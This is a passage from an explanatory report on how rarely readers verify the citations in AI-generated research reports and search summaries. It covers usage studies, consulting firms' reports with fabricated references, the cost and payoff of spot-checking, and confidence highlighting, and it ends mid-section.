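The closest evidence comes from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools, ScholarQA, answers a question with a literature summary in several sections, usually in about two minutes. It cites only research papers, so it is quicker and narrower than a deep research agent, but its reports look much the same. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words with about 75 in-text citations on average.

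In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of about 259,000 queries to ScholarQA and a companion search tool from February to August 2025. They used a language model to rate the quality of ScholarQA's reports. Users opened the page of at least one cited paper for 5.5% of the reports rated high-quality and 3.8% of those rated low-quality.

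Even these users may not have clicked to check a claim, and some probably wanted to read the paper. Haddad and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of satisfaction because people who clicked were more likely to return to the tool. If people had clicked mainly because they doubted a report, the worse reports should have attracted more clicks, but they attracted fewer.

ScholarQA also offers a quicker way to check. Clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper that is meant to support the claim, so a reader can compare the two without opening the paper's page. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth, a relative increase that would take a rate of 10% to 12.7%. Haddad and colleagues conclude that people learn to verify claims as they gain experience, although those who stayed for a fourth query may have been keener from the start. Because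 the system picks the excerpt, a reader who sees only the card won't find out if the paper qualifies the finding elsewhere.

About half of ScholarQA's users returned to a report they had already generated, typically several hours later. They seem to treat the reports as reference material, which makes an unchecked error more serious because a reader may use the same error more than once.

### Clicks on Google's summaries

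The best data on the general public comes from Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Software recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. The researchers repeated each search in April to see whether it produced an AI Overview, the AI summary Google shows above the results. About 18% of searches produced one.

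| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) also gives the 1% figure, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Chapekis and colleagues work at Pew and used the same month of browsing data. Their paper adds a statistical model that accounts for query type and differences between people. For the simplest queries, the odds of a click on a search result were about half as high when the page had a summary. The gap narrowed as queries got longer. The researchers didn't assign anyone to see a summary, so the model can't show that summaries caused the difference.

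The true share of visits that led to a cited source could be somewhat above 1%. Pew Research Center counted only the first three sources in each summary, and people on phones may have had to tap "Show more" before they saw any. It also counted only the next page each person visited, so it missed anyone who searched again before opening a source. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary.

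Even when a search page had no summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits, so 15% is a fairer comparison for the 1% than 100% would be.

Asta's click rate of 4% to 6% is higher than Google's 1%, but an Asta report has about 75 citations, while a Google summary usually displays three sources. Readers who clicked at all would have had to follow about five citations each for an Asta citation to be as likely to get a click as a Google source. Haddad and colleagues don't say how many papers these readers opened.

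### Students asked to judge accuracy

People who use a search engine or a literature tool may not be trying to verify anything. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, by contrast, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them.

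Readers seldom checked the sources. Ouyang and Narechania found the highest rates with ChatGPT, where students hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, but they don't make clear whether these are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so 12% of references would mean about one click per answer, while 12% of answers would mean clicks in about one answer in eight. The second interpretation would be close to the result of the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where participants hovered over a citation in about a tenth of the cited answers.

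Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen, whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated the least accurate of the nine systems.

This is weak evidence for any exact rate because there were only 12 students, all undergraduates. One question was why leaves change colour in the fall, and students who already knew the answer could judge the response without opening a source. The students also had nothing to lose by being wrong. Still, most of them didn't check the references even though they were explicitly asked to assess accuracy.

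### Some people always check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports the experiment that found the most checking. In it, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer, with links, appeared beside each question, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could chat with the bot, press a button that searched Google, or use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

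Participants opened at least one outside page for a little over 60% of the questions, but most people did so either every time or never. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people consulted a website for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some.

When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only about half that number were selective in practice. Some participants may have found all six questions doubtful, since the researchers had chosen questions that confuse chatbots. People may also overestimate how selective they are.

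Participants were no more likely to open a website to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to do so if they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion also led them to reject correct answers.

Trust was the strongest predictor of whether people visited a website, and those who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit one. As in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, it isn't clear whether trust reduced checking or checking reduced trust. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when a participant might already have caught the chatbot in several mistakes.

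Visiting more websites didn't make participants more accurate, partly because web pages disagree about the answers to the study's questions. Participants who tended to consult a second AI tool did better, though differences between the people may explain this as much as the tools do.

Several features of the experiment encouraged checking. Participants had a search button next to each question, were paid for correct answers, and knew that an extension was recording their browsing. Many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension. The 60% figure is therefore probably well above the rate of checking when nobody is watching.

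### What a missing click means

The same experiment provides the best reason not to equate checking with clicks on citations. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from links the chatbot had supplied. Participants did nearly all of their checking through their own searches.

People can also check a claim against what they already know. One ScholarQA user complained that a report was "leaving out some key details" from a 2013 paper. Anyone who knows the paper well could notice the omission without clicking a citation.

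Searching elsewhere is often a better way to check a claim than opening the citation, but it works best for facts that many sites report. The transport office may be the only body that counted bus journeys in Eastmere. If so, the councillor can't confirm the 12% rise by searching, because other pages will either omit it or repeat the office's press release.

Another objection is that many answers aren't worth checking. Somebody who wants to know when a film came out loses little if the answer is a year off. Chapekis and colleagues didn't sort searches by how much was at stake, and some of the decisions not to click were surely sensible. Accepting a correct answer without checking it also isn't overreliance.

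None of these studies tested whether people check more when more is at stake. Yazan and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and saw a lot of checking, but they had no unpaid group for comparison, and the bonus was only £0.10 a question.

Search summaries also differ greatly from deep research reports. The median summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, while deep research reports often run to several thousand. Someone who writes a detailed request and waits 20 minutes for the result presumably cares more about it than someone who types four words into Google. The low click rates in Asta's logs suggest that such readers don't check most of what they receive, but many of those users may have been exploring a topic with no decision to make. A stronger test of whether readers neglect sources would look at people whose work depends on references.

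### What authors and reviewers admit

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed researchers about references and received 94 valid responses. Of these, 39 (41.5%) said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17%) said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a reference of being fake.

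The first of these habits, copying a citation entry unchecked, risks little more than a misspelled name or a wrong year if the person has read the paper. Most respondents got their entries from the "Cite" button on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Citing an unread paper because an AI suggested it is much riskier, and far fewer people admitted to it.

People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents did so here, because 86.7% also reported verifying citations. The sample is small, and people who worry about fake references may have been more willing to respond to a survey about them.

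Xu and colleagues also used software to look up the titles of 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. They investigated the 2,530 references that the software couldn't match and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all the references checked. Most of the invalid references were untraceable, and the rest had the wrong title or other details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

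Sixteen papers cited a real paper under the same wrong title. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, gave an incorrect version of the title. The researchers who cited it probably copied the entry from the button or from one another, and reviewers did not catch the error in any of the 16 papers.

These results suggest why light checking has been good enough for academic papers. If only one reference in 3,000 is invalid, a reviewer who looks up all 50 references in a paper will usually find nothing wrong. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, AI systems had apparently invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. That rate is far higher, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns titles and the other links, and the software used by Xu and colleagues would have missed fake titles that closely resembled real ones. People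 who learned to trust references in human writing may also trust those in AI reports, where errors are far more common.

Neither figure covers real sources that don't support the claim, which reviewers probably check for even less often.

### Faulty references in consultants' reports

Some consulting firms' reports with false references have stayed in circulation for months, even though the firms have their own review procedures and clients may pay large sums for the advice. Five cases involving the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms became public between October 2025 and July 2026.

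| Firm | Subject | Published | Errors public by | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Welfare compliance, for the Australian government | July 2025 | October 2025 | A researcher |
| Deloitte Canada | Health staffing, for Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | The *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet |
| EY Canada | n/a | 2025 | May 2026 | GPTZero |
| KPMG | AI agents and customer experience | October 2025 | June 2026 | GPTZero |
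| PwC Middle East | Four reports, on topics including AI agents and government services | 2024–2026 | July 2026 | GPTZero |

A Canadian province paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, was listed on a nonexistent paper with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and promised "a small number of citation corrections". It said it had used AI to support some of the research citations, but not to write the report.

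Deloitte's Australian report cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Paoli reports that Deloitte had to refund part of its fee of about $290,000, though the firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings. EY Canada recalled its report after outside reviewers questioned the sources. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* puts the share of hallucinated references at up to 60%.

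GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the KPMG report. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* quotes its count of the 45 citations:

- 5 pointed accurately to real sources
- 28 had a paraphrased title or some false details, but GPTZero could match them to a real source
- 12 were too vague or flawed to judge.

Not all of the 28 citations were invented, and some readers could have tracked down the sources. The report's claims were a more serious problem. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what it said about their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The four organisations could recognise the errors without the citations because they knew what they had and hadn't done, which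 an ordinary reader wouldn't know.

GPTZero reported false citations and unverifiable claims in four PwC reports, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). One report promoted a PwC product with the unsupported claim that governments in four countries relied on it. PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" but did not explain how the errors got in, according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

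GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified its findings about KPMG and PwC before they became widely known. GPTZero's own account, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, says that an automated search found the reports. So in three of the five cases, the errors became known because a company used software to look for them, not because a client checked a reference.

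Of the firms, only Deloitte Australia named an AI tool it used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement in the KPMG case as unconfirmed. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* suggests that careless use of AI search may be to blame, but this is a guess. Nobody has shown that a deep research agent wrote any of these reports, so they are better evidence about source checking than about the agents.

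They are also a selected group, because errors don't make the news if a reader catches them before publication or if nobody finds them. No one can say how common the problem is without knowing how many reports GPTZero searched. Some readers may also have noticed a bad reference and kept quiet. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44% of respondents said they would ignore a suspicious reference or look into it privately.

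An invented paper is one of the easiest errors to detect, because a search for its title finds nothing. Yet the province's report was public for six months before the *Independent* exposed its false references, and KPMG's was public for more than seven before GPTZero exposed those. High stakes and a large fee evidently don't guarantee that anyone will search for the cited titles.

An error in a consultant's report can also spread. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which arise when people and AI systems repeat false claims from reports they consider credible. If someone had asked a deep research agent how the National Health Service uses AI before KPMG withdrew its report, the agent could have found the report, repeated one of its false claims and cited the report accurately.

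## How hard is it to check a long report properly?

In the August 2025 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, reports from OpenAI's agent averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per report. If it takes two minutes to open a source, find the right passage and compare it with the claim, checking every citation takes over six hours, while the agent probably wrote the report in less than half an hour.

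The two-minute figure is an assumption, and it is probably too low. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to check an article about the film industry. Even with the underlying dataset and several AI tools, participants took about 24 minutes to reach six verdicts, though that included time spent choosing claims and thinking aloud for the researchers.

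Some sources are also hard to obtain. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents software that checks the citations in scientific manuscripts. The software found the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, and only 35% of the biomedical ones. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online.

### What a few spot checks can show

A reader with less than six hours can check a random sample. In the reports from OpenAI's agent, 12.5% of the relevant statements were unsupported. If the same share of all claims is unsupported, the chance that a check of k random claims finds none of them is

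(1 − 0.125)^k

This gives a reader who checks 10 claims a 26% chance of finding nothing wrong in a report with around 18 unsupported claims, and a reader who checks 20 a 7% chance. The exact figures for a report of 142 claims are a point or two lower, because each claim checked leaves fewer to draw from. Even readers who check 20 claims will find only two or three of the 18 on average.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a reader should gain when a sample turns up no errors. The probability that the whole document is free of errors is then

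a / (a + (1 − a) × q)

where a is the probability before the check and q is the chance that a faulty document passes. Suppose a is 50%, a faulty document contains two false claims, and the reader checks five claims. If the document has 10 claims, passing raises the probability to 82%. If it has 80 claims, passing raises it to only 53%, so the check has told the reader almost nothing. Reaching 80% takes 5 checks in the short document and 40 in the long one.

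The calculation assumes that a long document has no more errors than a short one. If instead a fifth of the claims in any faulty document are wrong, an 80-claim document that passes the five-claim check still has a 76% chance of being free of errors. But if claims are wrong at anything like that rate, long reports almost always contain some errors, so the reader mainly needs to know where they are.

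### Which claims to check first

It makes more sense to start with the checks that prevent the most harm for the time they take than to check claims at random. The harm a check prevents depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how much damage the error would do. Random checking is as likely to pick a claim about the design of bus passes as the councillor's claim about lost fare income.

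Suppose the income claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, an error would do 10 units of damage, and checking takes four minutes. Checking it prevents 0.5 units of expected damage per minute. The bus pass claim has a 50% chance of being wrong, but an error would do only one unit of damage and checking takes two minutes, so checking it prevents 0.25 units per minute. The councillor should check the income claim first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

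*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of ordering such checks on 720 short answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately made wrong. There was enough time to check one answer in five. Checking in random order missed 80% of the wrong answers. When the checks started with the answers that fitted their sources worst, they missed about 60%. That is close to the best possible result, because 144 checks can catch at most 144 of the 360 errors.

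The advantage of checking the riskiest answers first was larger when errors were rarer. When 10% to 15% of the answers were wrong, a rate closer to that of the better research reports, this order missed only 18% to 24% of the errors, while a random order would still miss 80%.

These gains depend on a good estimate of risk. In the main test, ranking the answers by a self-confidence score missed 79% of the errors, hardly better than chance. The successful ranking used software to compare each answer with its source. A reader working alone would have to open the sources to do the same.

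Park and colleagues also recommend giving priority to errors that are easy to correct. Their ranking therefore favoured wrong numbers, which a reader can correct from a source, and left unchecked every answer that exaggerated the scope of its evidence. This suits deep research reports poorly, because exaggeration was the main fault that Singha Roy and colleagues found in the conclusions of newer models. Ease of correction also matters less to a councillor who can delete a doubtful claim instead of repairing it.

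### Experts who missed planted errors

Even a reader who checks the right claims must be able to recognise an error in them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on full deep research reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management who had all published as first author in their area. Each student wrote six research questions in that area, received reports from three deep research agents (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one), and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies there were only five students.

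The researchers selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims that were central to its argument or that an AI checker flagged as doubtful. The experts had to decide whether the research literature as a whole supported each claim. This is harder than checking a citation, because the cited paper may be outdated or disputed.

About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make most of these, the researchers took a real sentence from the report and introduced an error of a kind they had seen agents make:

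- They swapped the names of two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
- They changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300.
- They turned persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores into the "primary factor".

With this method, the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. The remaining tests were narrow, unaltered claims that they had checked against the cited source.

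The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. When they later saw the answers, they agreed with 99.3% of them, so a faulty answer key doesn't explain the low score.

Huang and colleagues had seen some likely reasons in a pilot study. The evidence for one claim could be scattered over several technical papers and take hours to assemble. Specialists in one branch of language model research were slower and made more mistakes on a neighbouring one. Annotators concentrated well on the first few claims and then lost focus. The researchers didn't measure how much each problem contributed.

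Checking a single sentence can take a lot of work. One report by the agents wrongly stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. To reject this, the expert had to find out that the cited press release was about other studies and that PILLAR wasn't due to finish until December 2025. Other trials had reported similar preferences, so the claim would have sounded right to someone who knew the field.

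### What the 60.8% figure measures

This figure depends heavily on the mix of test claims. Huang and colleagues planned four unsupported claims for every supported one, so an expert who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 80%.

The final test set has 143 hidden claims, of which 120 contain planted errors and 23 are sound, so the ratio of sound to flawed claims is closer to one to five. The experts scored 60.8%, or 87 correct verdicts. If they accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 errors, or 73%. They therefore accepted between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, a direct measure of overreliance among people who were trying to find mistakes.

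The 60.8% figure shows that experts miss many errors, but they would probably misjudge less than 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, where most claims are sound. In the test set, 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported. An expert who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would judge 87% of these claims correctly.

The results for the film article were similar. Participants correctly judged 42 of 45 true claims but only 15 of 29 misleading ones, for an overall score of 77%. With four misleading claims for every true one, the same success rates would have produced a score of 60%. Most of the mistakes were about a single claim, which exaggerated the high average rating of dramas into a universal preference for serious films.

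### Judging disputes instead of checking alone

After the experts had worked alone, Huang and colleagues showed them AI checkers' verdicts in three further rounds. When a checker disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it had to supply evidence and an explanation. The expert compared the checker's case with the case for the current verdict, and changed the verdict only if the checker's case was stronger. The experts were told that both the checkers' verdicts and their own contained mistakes, but not how good each checker was.

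| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The largest gain came in the first round with a checker. The experts had been wrong about 56 of the 143 hidden claims. The checker was right about 40 of these, which led the experts to correct 32. It was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had judged correctly, but they switched to the wrong answer on only four. The experts were clearly weighing the evidence, since adopting all of the checker's verdicts would have given them about 73% accuracy instead of 80%.

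The method could not correct the remaining 16 claims in that round because the experts and the checker had both got them wrong, which left no dispute to settle. Later checkers helped partly because they found evidence that the earlier one had missed.

The experts also saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked them without AI, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. Most of the hidden claims were wrong, which could also make a suspicious checker look more accurate than they are.

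Even with this help, the whole project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. That total includes a further set of computer science reports that the researchers checked themselves. At that rate, a report with 142 claims would take 60 hours. An average claim would probably take less time, because the researchers had picked out important and doubtful ones, but the rate suggests that the six-hour estimate covers only a fairly shallow check.

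### What an AI checker can take over

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in the last two rounds, works much like a deep research agent. It also reads the whole report for context and asks detailed questions about each document it finds.

DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly. Four older fact-checking programs, which mostly match claims against short search extracts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. However, the experts settled many of the final verdicts after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, which gives it an advantage on this test.

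Checking one claim cost about $1.16 at December 2025 prices, or $165 for a report with 142 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to about $30 a report and the accuracy to 76.3%. The prices and models are now at least a year old.

DeepFact-Eval isn't accurate enough to certify a report, but it can help a reader choose which claims to check. Its published scores imply that it catches about three quarters of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 12% of supported ones. In a 142-claim report with 18 unsupported claims, it would flag about 28 claims, including 13 or 14 of the unsupported ones. A reader who checked 28 claims at random would expect to find only three or four unsupported ones.

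*FactReview* (2026) reported a similar benefit for reviewing research papers. Master's and PhD students who had an AI-generated report on a paper found 9.4 issues in 25 minutes on average, compared with 5.6 issues in 96 minutes for those working alone. Mocan and colleagues' software took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, but agreed with a human annotator on only 71% of citations in a small test.

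### When checking is worth the cost

The effort described so far suggests that readers often can't check everything. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses a simple model to show when they shouldn't try to. The model is about scientists deciding what to do with papers whose authors vary in reputation, but the same reasoning applies to a single claim in a report.

Let p be the probability that the claim is right, V the value of using a true claim, D the damage from using a false one, and c the cost of checking. The reader can ignore the claim, trust it, or check it and use it only if it turns out to be right. The average payoffs are:

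- Ignore: 0
- Trust: pV − (1 − p)D
- Check: pV − c

Checking a claim is at least as good as ignoring it when pV − c ≥ 0, or equivalently when p ≥ c/V. Below this threshold, the claim is too unlikely to be right to be worth checking.

Checking is at least as good as trusting when pV − c ≥ pV − (1 − p)D. The pV terms cancel, leaving c ≤ (1 − p)D, or p ≤ 1 − c/D. Above this point, the claim is so likely to be right that a check costs more than the damage it would prevent on average. Checking therefore pays only when

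c/V ≤ p ≤ 1 − c/D

As c rises, the lower limit goes up and the upper limit comes down. They meet when c/V = 1 − c/D, which gives

c = VD / (V + D)

If checking costs more than this, it never pays, whatever the value of p.

Suppose a true claim is worth 10 to the councillor, a false one does 40 in damage, and checking takes 6 in effort. The lower limit is 6/10 = 0.60 and the upper limit is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. Checking is never the best choice if it takes more than 400/50 = 8 in effort. The table shows the value of each choice for three claims, with the best choice in the last column.

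| Probability that the claim is right | Ignore | Trust | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −15 | −1 | Ignore |
| 0.70 | 0 | −5 | 1 | Check |
| 0.90 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Trust |

Not checking can therefore be rational even when many claims are wrong. If 87.5% of a report's claims are right and the councillor can't tell which, trusting each claim has an average payoff of 3.75, while checking each one has an average payoff of 2.75. The councillor will accept some false claims, which is overreliance by the usual definition, but no other policy would do better when checking subtracts 6 from the payoff. If checking subtracted 2 instead, the upper limit would rise to 0.95 and the councillor should check every claim.

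The model assumes that a check catches every error, but the experts in *DeepFact* caught only 53% to 73% of them. Kuhle notes that the formula can allow for missed errors. If a check catches only a share η of errors, the highest cost at which checking can be worthwhile falls to η × VD/(V + D). At the experts' rates, that limit is about 4.2 to 5.8 in the example, so checking at a cost of 6 would never be worthwhile.

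How much a reader gives up to check a report also depends on what else they could do with the time. Kuhle argues that as AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same limited attention, so readers give up more with each check. They then check a smaller share of the papers and rely more on the author's reputation. People who receive many AI reports may similarly come to trust or dismiss them according to which company's agent wrote them.

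People may also check too little when others bear most of the damage from a mistake. Suppose a false claim does 40 units of harm to the town but only 10 to the councillor. Checking is now worthwhile for the councillor only if the effort counts as less than 5 units of harm. If it counts as 6, the councillor will trust a claim with a 70% chance of being right, although the town would want it checked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this idea in a mathematical model of workers and institutions. It shows that perfectly rational workers can check less than their employer would want, and that a tiny difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks AI output or accepts it unchecked.

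### Trusting for the wrong reasons

In Kuhle's model, trust does harm when the reader overestimates p, the chance that a claim is right. If the councillor thinks p is 90% and it is really 70%, trusting the claim appears to gain 5 on average but actually loses 5. Checking it would have gained 1. A councillor who instead underestimates p, putting it at 50% when it is really 90%, will ignore the claim and miss an average gain of 5.

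Citations, length and polish could therefore do damage without making anyone careless. If they raise the reader's estimate of p above 0.85 when the true value is lower, the reader will skip checks that were worth making and feel justified in doing so. Underestimating D has the same effect, for example if the councillor doesn't realise that the whole budget depends on one figure.

Knowing the average p for a report isn't enough either. Suppose three quarters of the claims are certain to be right and the rest have a 50% chance, so that 87.5% are right on average. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart does best to trust everything, with an average payoff of 3.75 per claim. If the reader could tell which claims were certain, trusting those and ignoring the rest would double the average to 7.5 without any checking.

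People who never check may never find out that their estimate is wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its answers, and otherwise form a vaguer, overly optimistic impression. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about people, but it is plausible because an unsupported claim often causes no visible trouble for months.

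Random checks are useful for estimating how much of a report is right, even though they are a poor way to catch errors. A sample of the riskiest claims will make the report look worse than it is. Twenty random checks, which take about 40 minutes at two minutes each, will usually show whether it is closer to 60% or 95% right. The estimate will still be too high if the reader overlooks errors. Someone who catches only half of them will take a report that is 60% right for one that is 80% right.

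## Does marking uncertain passages help readers?

Confidence marks can make readers trust an AI answer less without making them better at spotting which parts are wrong. The most encouraging result comes from short explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Nearly all the experiments below used short answers. One research team has built a deep research agent that scores the claims in its reports, but the team tested the scores on benchmark questions, not on readers.

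### Where a confidence score comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to get a confidence score from the model itself. Software can also compare each claim with outside sources.

| Basis of the score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | How likely the model was to choose the words it wrote | The model may hesitate between "rose" and "grew" without any doubt about the fact |
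| Repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer when asked several times | Errors that the model makes every time |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | Models tend to overstate their confidence |
| Comparison with sources | Whether other pages agree with the claim | Errors in those pages, and true claims that no page covers |

Villavicencio and colleagues used word probabilities to shade individual words. A language model gives a probability to each token it writes, and one word may take several tokens. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities for all the tokens in a word and calculated

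uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

If a model wrote "Eastmere" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average log probability would be about −0.51 and the uncertainty 40%. This uncertainty is about the model's choice of word, and it is only an indirect indication of whether the sentence is true.

Steyvers and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in a fact. They showed GPT-4o mini its own answer to a trivia question, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. They note that asking a model to state its confidence has been less accurate than reading its probabilities, but also works when those probabilities aren't available.

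The false claim that Eastmere's bus journeys rose by 12% could pass all of these tests. An agent that has just read the figure in a press release will probably write it with high confidence, find the same press release on every run, and say that it is sure. Other websites may repeat the figure. None of the scores would show that the counting machines were faulty.

### Calibrated marks can still hide errors

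A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often claims with that score are right. Of 100 claims marked 80%, about 80 should be right. Readers can't judge calibration from a single claim, because a claim marked 80% will sometimes be wrong even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a reader where the errors are. For example, a report in which 80 of 100 claims are right could be marked in three different ways. With the payoffs from the earlier example (10 for using a right claim, −40 for using a false one, and −6 for a check that catches every error), the councillor does best to trust claims with more than an 85% chance of being right, check those between 60% and 85%, and ignore the rest.

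| Marks | How many are right | Calibrated? | Average payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims marked 80% | 80 of 100 | Yes | 2 |
| 80 claims marked 95%, 20 marked 20% | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 | Yes | 6 |
| The same 80 marked 99%, the same 20 marked 90% | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 | No | 0 |

If every claim carries the same 80% mark, the councillor has to check them all. If the marks are 95% and 20%, the councillor can trust the 80 strong claims and ignore the 20 weak ones without checking any. If the marks are 99% and 90%, the councillor trusts everything, and the damage from the 20 errors cancels out the benefit of the 80 right claims.

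The overconfident marks still put the claims in a useful order. A councillor who ignored the percentages and checked the 20 claims with the lowest marks would find 16 of the 20 errors. Readers can use a good ranking to decide what to check, but they need calibrated percentages to know how much to trust the rest.

### Highlighted answers lose trust

In the experiment by Li and Aral on AI search, 817 people saw answers with coloured highlighting and no references. Green meant Google had found "content that's likely similar to the statement", and orange meant it had found content that was probably different, or nothing relevant. The researchers coloured the text by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims with conflicting evidence online. The colours therefore showed whether online sources supported a claim, but not the model's own probabilities.

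People trusted the highlighted answers 0.157 points less than plain ones on the 7-point scale, and were 0.179 points less willing to share them. Each participant saw some answers with both colours and others with orange only. They trusted the orange-only answers 0.338 points less than those with both colours, and were 0.490 points less willing to share them.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it marks high or low confidence. Their experiment supports only part of this, because nobody saw an answer with only green (high-confidence) highlighting. Most of the drop in trust also seems to come from answers with only orange (low-confidence) highlighting. If orange-only and two-colour answers appeared equally often, people trusted the two-colour answers about as much as those without highlighting.

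Highlighting can lower readers' trust without improving their judgement. It significantly reduced trust in the two answers that Li and Aral knew to contain errors, on inflation and vaccines, but also in the answers on taxes, healthcare and climate change. Some of this distrust may have been deserved, since there was conflicting evidence on the claims highlighted in orange. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they doubted only the orange passages.

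They also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one, and almost three seconds less than that when orange was the only colour. The colours may have helped them find the weak points faster, or given them a reason to dismiss the answer without reading it closely. Highlighting can be useful for some tasks. Li and Aral cite earlier research in which it helped programmers spot problems in AI-written code and alerted shoppers to misleading product information.

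### Words that match the model's confidence

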